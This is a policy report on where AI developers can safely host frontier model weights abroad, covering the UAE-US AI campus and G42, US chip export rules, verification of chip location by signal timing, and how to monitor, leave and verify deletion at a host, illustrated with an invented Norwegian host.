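When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a technology agreement that included a data-centre campus of up to five gigawatts. The US Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them across the region. The UAE promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as its own.

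Reuters reported that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, 20% of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The governments did not announce that split when they presented the agreement, so it may have changed.

The UAE-US AI Campus is planned to reach five gigawatts. Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The partners announced that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) uses the name Stargate for all five gigawatts, so it is unclear how much of the campus the figure of more than $30 billion covers.

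Accounts of the opening phase differ too. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports officials' claim that 500 megawatts would be running by the end of the year. The more common figure is 200 megawatts, which fits the construction under way. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that Khazna, the G42 subsidiary building the site, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment. The National reported that everything beyond the first phase was still only planned in late October.

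### The chips approved so far

Microsoft published its own figures in November 2025, and the Commerce Department announced G42's that month. Oracle's quantity is not public.

| When | Recipient | What the United States approved |
|---|---|---|
| Under the Biden administration | Microsoft | The equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | The equivalent of another 60,400 A100s |
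| Autumn 2025 | Oracle | Quantity not published |
| November 2025 | G42 | The equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies | Chips without individual licences, with no quantities listed |

G42's 35,000 chips would fill about 486 racks. At roughly 140 kilowatts a rack, they would draw nearly 70 megawatts before cooling, about a third of the first phase's capacity. If each chip counts as 54,000 TPP, the total is about 1.9 billion TPP. The abandoned 2025 rule would normally have limited the whole country to 790 million TPP through 2027, unless a host obtained validated end user status.

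The last row of the table comes from a rule that BIS put into effect on 10 July 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries, partly because of the UAE's help against Iran. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that it did not open chip exports to the country in general. A supplier still needs a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The American companies on the list are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Elon Musk's X.AI, along with their subsidiaries. Others can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce is supposed to decide within 30 days.

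G42 and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or successfully apply to stay on the list. BIS did not explain what becoming a US company would involve. Moving G42's headquarters to Texas might satisfy a test based on headquarters location while leaving the same people in Abu Dhabi in control.

### What the November rule did to the Emirates

Summaries of the November 2026 rule differ on whether its new destination controls cover the UAE. Holland & Knight lists a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. The Bureau of Industry and Security leaves the UAE out of its summary of the controls. WilmerHale and National Law Review also leave it out, listing only Malaysia and four other countries.

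The July rule probably explains the difference, because it already required licences for the UAE and exempted listed entities. For the most powerful chips, BIS was enforcing that requirement through a worldwide control left over from the 2025 rule. In November, BIS abolished the worldwide control and, according to Morrison Foerster, restored the older licence requirements for three groups of countries, D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE had left D:4 in July, so BIS would have had to name it separately to keep the licence requirement in force.

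If this reading is right, Holland & Knight is describing new wording for an existing restriction, and the listed companies keep their exemption. The reading is an inference from how the two rules fit together, and BIS's summary does not confirm it. An exporter should check the amended section 742.6 before relying on the exemption.

### The conditions, and whether training is allowed

The Commerce Department made G42's November 2025 licence conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and Smith said Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions". Morgan Lewis notes that the administration has applied many of the 2025 rule's controls case by case. The unpublished terms may therefore resemble the 19 abandoned conditions, but a developer cannot assume they include any particular one.

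| Question | Public answer | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the site? | American companies, according to the Commerce Department; Khazna builds it | Who employs the guards, technicians and network staff |
| Who may use it? | Customers across the region, subject to the worldwide limit on serving companies from Macau and D:5 countries | Any further list of barred customers or uses |
| What share serves American companies? | 80% of the chips, in a reported draft | The final share |
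| What must the host report? | G42's licence required security reports of some kind | Their contents and frequency |
| Who inspects? | BIS has an export control officer in the UAE | How often anyone counts the chips or tests the security |

Under the July list, G42 can now receive chips without a licence, and the list contains no security conditions for them. It is unclear whether the terms of G42's earlier licence also cover these chips.

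It is also unknown whether developers may train frontier models at the campus or store their newest weights there. BIS removed its general control on weights in November, and the July rule does not restrict approved companies to inference. But the private terms of a licence, or of the agreement between the governments, could restrict them to inference.

Inference with closed models seems to be allowed. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that some closed weights were already in the country. It did not say which versions these were or where it kept each copy.

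G42's 35,000 chips would be enough to train a model that the 2025 rule would have controlled. If each chip sustained 900 trillion operations a second, together they would reach the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 37 days. The rule would have banned that training in the UAE without special permission. It would have allowed controlled weights to be stored at a secure site that an American company owned or operated, so the plan for OpenAI and Oracle to run Stargate UAE would have mattered a great deal. Without the rule, the plan matters mainly because the developer wants to know who can access its machines.

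### Putting the checks to the campus

OpenAI passes the legal check more easily than Anthropic, which was not on the July list. If Anthropic rented the chips from Oracle, the parties would have to settle whether a remote customer counts as an end user, as in Malaysia. Listed companies are still subject to the worldwide control on computing for restricted customers, so G42 would need a licence before renting about 223 of its newest chips to companies from China. Any contract with G42 that runs past April 2027 should let the developer leave if G42 loses its approval.

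Ownership is harder to assess. G42 is based in Abu Dhabi, so it passes a headquarters test. Microsoft has some influence through its investment and board seat, but a minority shareholder with one director cannot normally overrule the chairman. A developer should ask for G42's full share register, any special voting rights, and evidence of what happened to the Chinese investments.

The UAE government would hardly need a court order to influence the host, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is its national security adviser. It also has commercial influence over OpenAI, one of the campus's main tenants. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, owns shares in OpenAI. On 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI and G42, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). A government that is host,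 customer and investor can put pressure on a developer without a formal order. The United States also has power over the site, because it can withdraw an approval or stop the next delivery of chips.

Excluding Huawei is the best-known condition on equipment, but a promise to remove its products doesn't identify what other Chinese equipment remains. The developer should ask G42 to list every remaining Chinese component with its own software, including at sites the developer will not use, because a single cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips elsewhere in the group could put G42's supply of American chips at risk. Power equipment also matters. Masdar, the Emirati renewable energy company, chose the Chinese manufacturer CATL to supply batteries for a huge solar project that will feed the national grid. The batteries could not expose a model's weights, but a fault or sabotage could interrupt the power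 supply.

An audit would have to start almost from nothing, because neither the July rule nor the announcement of G42's licence names a security level, an assessor or a test result. The developer should choose its own security level and insist on testing the actual buildings while Khazna's technicians are on shift. If G42 or its government refused, that would be a good reason to keep sensitive weights elsewhere.

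Even if OpenAI and Oracle control the servers, Khazna's staff may control the doors, cooling and repairs. The developer can keep its encryption keys outside the UAE, release them only to machines that pass attestation, and cap outgoing data with its own equipment. But if an attack in a regional war cut the cables to the key server, machines that restarted could not load the model. A backup key server inside the country would solve that problem, but local authorities could gain access to it, so the developer would have to decide whether it feared an outage more than theft of the weights.

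### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Humain, the AI company of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, received approval for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips at the same time and on the same stated terms as G42. NDTV Profit reports that Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. Its ties to the state are at least as close as G42's, since Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. The main difference is legal. The July upgrade applied only to the UAE, whereas ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* lists Saudi Arabia among the D:1 and D:4 countries for which the November rule restored chip licence requirements. A developer using Humain would therefore depend more on individual licences for each expansion, which gives the United States more chances to impose conditions. Humain also plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Musk's company, which raises the same questions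 about training and weights.

### The case for using the Emirates

The American government wants partners to build on American technology so that they don't turn to China. The agreement gives the UAE a strong reason to stay with American technology, because it needs American approval for each new generation of chips. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that his country was "all in on American tech", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). An ambassador could be expected to say this. G42's decision to drop Chinese suppliers is stronger evidence, because it had a real commercial cost and came before the company received its largest approvals.

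Electricity gives developers a stronger reason to build in the UAE. Projects waiting to connect to the American grid total about 2,300 gigawatts, and a new AI campus can wait years. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. Khazna enclosed its first two buildings within about a year of the announcement, and its commercial chief said that in three decades in the industry he had never seen a project of that size move so fast.

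The UAE does not have five gigawatts of spare power, however. The National cites an estimate that the country used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, only three of them in data centres. A one-gigawatt load running all year would use almost nine terawatt-hours, and the full campus would use about 44, a quarter of current national consumption. A $6.1 billion project with 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries should deliver one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a new one-gigawatt gas plant will serve data centres. Together these would power two-fifths of the campus if no other customers used their electricity.

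### The case against

Some American officials worried about the Gulf states' continuing ties to Beijing and feared that the chips or AI systems could help China's military. Smuggling tens of thousands of chips out of a well-known campus would be difficult if someone counted them regularly. A Chinese company renting computing time through an intermediary would be easier to miss, especially in a major trading hub with many foreign companies. BIS considers the UAE a regional leader in controlling sensitive exports and works with its authorities to stop diversion, but outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work without published inspection results.

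The United States can withhold chips, but it will be reluctant to do so once American companies have billions of dollars in equipment and many customers in Abu Dhabi. The host could then break a minor condition and reasonably expect to be forgiven. Developers have a further reason to make their own checks. In 2025 MGX used a digital currency issued by a Trump family company to make a $2 billion investment. This makes the chip approvals weaker evidence that officials judged the site on security alone, though it does not show that the money influenced the approvals.

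Iranian attacks damaged two of Amazon's Emirati data centres in March 2026, and a month later a video from Iran's military identified Stargate as a target, The National reports. Khazna says its data centres kept running throughout. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites with underground facilities, air defences and duplicate power and cooling. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that AI sites across the region could be targets if the war resumed.

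Dispersal would help a developer keep a service running, since one strike would destroy less of it. It would also put copies of the weights in more buildings, each with its own guards and technicians, and give the UAE's armed forces a larger role in protecting them. Dispersal would hinder training more than inference, especially under the draft SL5 standard, which may make it infeasible to spread a training run over several sites.

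On the public evidence, a developer could reasonably use the campus for inference with published or older models, provided it kept its own encryption keys and had spare capacity in another region. The campus offers electricity and fast construction, and losing a copy of such a model would be tolerable. The developer should not send its newest unpublished weights or train a frontier model there until it has read the private conditions, tested the finished buildings and settled who controls the people inside them. G42 may be able to meet these requirements, but its approval to receive chips does not show that it has, and the developer could not recover the weights if they were stolen.

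## Monitoring a host, withdrawing approval and moving the model

A developer approves a host based on its current owners, customers, staff and equipment, any of which can change within a month. The developer has to decide in advance which changes will make it review the approval and how it will learn of them. It also needs a way to leave the host, including somewhere else to run the model, because otherwise it can do little about a problem it discovers.

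### What should reopen the decision

| Event | Why it matters | How the developer could learn of it | How a state could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New owner, director or lender | Someone new may be able to direct the host | Notice under the contract; company registers | Investment reviews; licence applications |
| New large customer | The host may now need an export licence, or an attacker may be on nearby machines | Notice under the contract | Suppliers' customer checks; usage records |
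| New subcontractor | Its staff may be able to reach the machines | A right to approve subcontractors; door and login records | Site inspections |
| Change in law | A government may gain power over the host or cut off its chips | Its own lawyers; the host | Its embassies and trade officials |
| Security incident | An intruder may have copied or altered the model | The host's report; alarms on the key server | Incident reports; intelligence |
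| More capable model | The host's security may now be too weak | Its own tests of the model | The developer's disclosures |

The last event is easy to overlook because nothing about the host has changed. If Halden Compute, the invented Norwegian host, was approved at SL3 for last year's model, the developer should decide again whether to approve it before sending a model that needs SL4.

A developer can review its approval of a host without moving out. While it investigates a new shareholder in the host, it can keep its present model in Narvik and hold back the next one. It needs the host to notify it before a planned change, such as a sale, and within hours of an incident.

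### Records, counts and visits

A host's own reports are easy to collect but depend on its honesty, so the developer should compare them with records the host does not control. For example, the developer's key server logs each machine's request to load the model. If Halden reports 1,250 servers and the log contains requests from 1,262, the developer needs an explanation for the other twelve.

Usage records can reveal a new large customer. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing and can in principle cut off access at once. A customer can avoid attention by splitting its work among several accounts or hosts. Some of the experts Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a customer could split a job across about ten clusters, the threshold for monitoring might have to be ten times lower. Hosts would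 then have to compare payment details and login times across many accounts, including those of researchers and small companies that aren't trying to evade monitoring.

Someone also has to check that the chips are still there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. This requires permission to enter but no new technology. Inspectors can open a random sample of servers rather than all of them. Halden's 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers, and if 5% of the servers were missing their chips, a random check of 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

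Governments also learn of problems from insiders and journalists. Under a bill described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, whistleblowers would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Bloomberg reported finding servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte, which made the servers, then confirmed that they had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia.

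### How many inspectors there are

BIS has too few inspectors to visit every foreign data centre often. In the mid-2020s it had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered most of South-East Asia. These officers, visiting colleagues and embassy staff together completed about 1,500 checks worldwide in 2023, on exported goods of every kind.

There seems to be no public count of the foreign data centres that hold advanced American chips, or of how many BIS inspects. If there were 300 and BIS visited each four times a year, the 1,200 visits would take up four-fifths of its 2023 capacity, leaving few inspectors for other goods such as aircraft parts and machine tools. Inspectors also need access, which in China depends on the commerce ministry's cooperation.

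Nvidia sends staff to customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are where they should be. This adds inspection capacity, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in its customers passing. Tang and Tran therefore see remote location checks mainly as a way to decide where to send scarce inspectors, such as to a site whose chips have stopped responding or seem to be in the wrong country.

### Locating a chip by timing its answers

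The best-developed method of checking a chip's location uses a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and measures how long the answer takes. The signature identifies the chip, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

A chip's greatest possible distance from a landmark is half the round-trip delay multiplied by the signal's speed. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Tromsø receives a reply from one of Halden's chips after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away (half of 3, times 200). It could be in Narvik, about 150 kilometres from Tromsø, or in northern Sweden or Finland, but not in Russia or China.

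A cautious checker would use the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, in case someone had relayed the signal by radio. The limit then becomes 450 kilometres, which includes a strip of Russia. A second landmark in Bodø can rule out Russia. If it gets an answer from the chip in 2.5 milliseconds, the chip must also be within 375 kilometres of Bodø, and no part of Russia is that close.

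*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a host can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one proves little, because the chip might be in Shanghai or the network might be busy. The method is more precise when landmarks are nearby. In the paper's tests, it located one chip to within 79 kilometres where landmarks were dense, but another only to within 298 kilometres where the nearest landmark was farther away.

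Timing is harder to fake than a GPS reading or an internet address, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a basic working prototype on Nvidia's H100 and suggests that chip makers could add the feature through a firmware update.

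The main weakness of this location check is the chip's secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. A smuggler could put the key on a small computer in Narvik and have it respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. Even an accurate result shows only where the chip is. The delay would be the same if a company in Beijing were renting the chip or a technician were copying the model on it.

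### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks on whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The bill would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

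The bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

The committee's version of the Act is looser than the chip-tracking requirement its supporters often describe. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, and the department could choose regular audits or inventories at the customer's site instead of timing signals. ZDNet Korea notes that the bill does not require companies to build in tracking or a remote off switch, and that the Secretary of Commerce could waive some of the rules to protect American competitiveness.

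Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits would give a dishonest host time to prepare. A host that expects inspectors every March can borrow chips for the week to replace missing ones, so some visits should be unannounced.

The chip makers' trade association opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, one of its members, seems to have been more confident in private. Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

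On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring tool. A program on each server sends data about the chips to Nvidia and checks their identity and firmware through attestation. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool uses communication delays to judge whether chips are in authorised places. Hosts can show the results to BIS in an audit.

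By Nvidia's count, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) says that Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the chips covered or explained what happens to a host that refuses. It also reports that the tool's attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Halden's H100s might therefore not get the full check. According to an estimate from Georgetown University, timing checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

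A developer should ask Halden to share the tool's reports, but also check what the tool sends out. A tool that continuously sends data from the servers needs an outgoing connection, which a developer with a strict output cap is trying to limit. For its most sensitive machines, the developer might have to rely on inspections instead.

### The customer checks on chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) faced the same problem of checking a host after delivery when it relaxed its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026. Until then it had normally refused licences for advanced chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within these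 limits, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not.

The applicant, usually the chip's supplier, must certify that the Chinese buyer checks its customers to keep out military users and blacklisted parties, including those who would use the chips remotely. The applicant must also describe these checks and the site's physical security, and list any intended remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. A buyer that rents out the chips must not transfer weights trained on them to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

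Other conditions limit the total computing power of a given chip model exported to China to half of what American customers have received. Each shipment must also have a sample tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory.

Tang and Tran doubt that BIS can verify how buyers in China use the chips. Someone can move chips after they arrive, shell companies can hide the real users, and commercial work is hard to separate from military work. Suppose a cloud company in Hangzhou lists an online retailer as a remote user, and the retailer lets a military institute use its account. The military gets the computing power even though the laboratory measured the chips correctly and the supplier passed on the list in good faith. The condition on weights is even harder to check, because copying a file leaves nothing for BIS to count.

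The best defence of the conditions is that they create a record. BIS can compare the names with intelligence reports, and a false certificate gives it a reason to refuse later licences or punish the supplier. But this helps only if BIS discovers that the certificate is false, and there are many chips to check. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, citing records released by a House committee chairman. The records do not show how many arrived. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China, Eastland reports, but any already there still need checking.

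### Withdrawing approval

The order of the steps a developer takes to withdraw from a host depends on the reason. If Halden announces that it will have an unacceptable new owner in three months, the developer can give notice, prepare a second host, move its users and then shut down the Narvik machines. If the developer suspects that someone is copying the model now, it should cut off the keys and stop the machines first, and accept that users will lose service.

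Revoking the keys does not affect machines that are already running the model. The developer can send them an instruction to stop and clear their memory, but Halden could block the instruction by disconnecting the network. A safer method is to make each machine renew its permission every hour and shut down if it gets no answer, but a long network fault would then also stop the service.

If the host's drives only ever held encrypted weights, the developer can then make the weights unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. It should still have the drives shredded while its own staff watch, and check the drives' serial numbers against its register. The register should include failed drives awaiting return to their maker, backups, and files that engineers saved while investigating faults. A developer that owns the drives can take them away instead.

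A government has less control over the chips left behind. BIS can refuse the host new chips or put it on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed, but it cannot easily recover chips from another country. Nvidia says its location software cannot switch chips off.

### Why deletion cannot be proved

Halden can show the developer an empty drive, but it cannot show that no other copy exists. Copying a file does not change the original, and the copy could be on a drive in another city.

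Technical proofs of erasure have the same limit. A checker can send a device enough random data to fill its memory, then ask for a hash of that data. If the device has no other memory, it can answer correctly only by overwriting what it held before. But this doesn't show whether someone had already copied the erased data to another device.

The developer can estimate how much data could have left. Suppose its own equipment limited Narvik's outgoing data to 0.5 megabits per second for the last 60 days of the contract. At most 324 gigabytes could have passed through, less than a third of a one-terabyte model. But if a thief had compressed the model to a sixteenth of its size, it would have been only 62.5 gigabytes, and all of it could have been sent. The estimate also leaves out drives that someone carried out of the building, so the developer needs the entry records and camera footage as well.

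If the host's staff could have read the weights, the developer should plan for the possibility that a copy exists. The developer can replace passwords and keys, but it can't change a copy that someone else holds.

### How long a move would take

Suppose the developer is using 16,000 H100s in Narvik to train a model with one trillion weights. A full checkpoint takes up about 14 terabytes because it holds each weight, a more precise copy of it and two running averages. The training text takes up another 80 terabytes. The times in the table are rough estimates, except for the transfer time, which is calculated.

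| Task | Time | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer the checkpoint and text | 21 hours at 10 gigabits per second | The connection |
| Set up and test the software on the same kind of chip | One to three weeks | The new site's network, security checks and trial runs |
| Adapt the software to another maker's chips | Three to nine months | How much code the engineers must rewrite and test |
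| Obtain 16,000 chips | No wait if reserved; several months to over a year if not | Chip supply, and about 20 megawatts of power before cooling |

The chips therefore matter far more than the data. The developer could resume training within a few weeks if it had reserved a cluster of the same kind. Otherwise, it might have to wait for a host to buy servers or finish a building.

However, security measures can slow the transfer. With a cap of 0.5 megabits per second on outgoing data, the checkpoint would take about seven years to leave Narvik. The developer should therefore carry encrypted checkpoints to its own premises on drives, perhaps once a week. The developer would then lose at most a week of training if Halden locked it out.

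The cap does not delay moving a finished model, because the developer already has the weights at home and nothing has to leave Narvik.

### Whether to keep a second host

Using a second host makes an interruption much less likely to stop the developer's work, but it raises the risk that the weights are stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 5% chance of a long shutdown and a 2% chance of losing the weights to a thief in any year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both hosts have a long shutdown in the same year is only 0.25%, but the chance of a theft from at least one of them is almost 4%. The same pattern holds for any small risks, and a theft, unlike an interruption, cannot be undone.

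For most developers, the best compromise is to reserve chips at the second host without storing the newest weights there. Sending the weights takes less than half an hour, so keeping a copy ready saves little time. The developer can install and test its software in advance with a dummy model, and send the real weights only if it has to move.

Keeping 1,600 spare H100s idle would cost about $28 million a year at an assumed price of $2 an hour each, and a full replacement for the Narvik cluster would cost ten times as much. The developer can avoid most of this waste by using the second site for older or published models and pausing that work in an emergency. A service that cannot stop even for a day, such as one for hospitals, could switch to an older model until the newer one was ready.

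Both hosts may depend on Nvidia's chips and American licences even if they have different owners and are in different countries, so a single American decision could affect both. The developer should practise the move at least once a year to check that the 16,000 chips in the contract are available and that the second host has not rented them to someone else.
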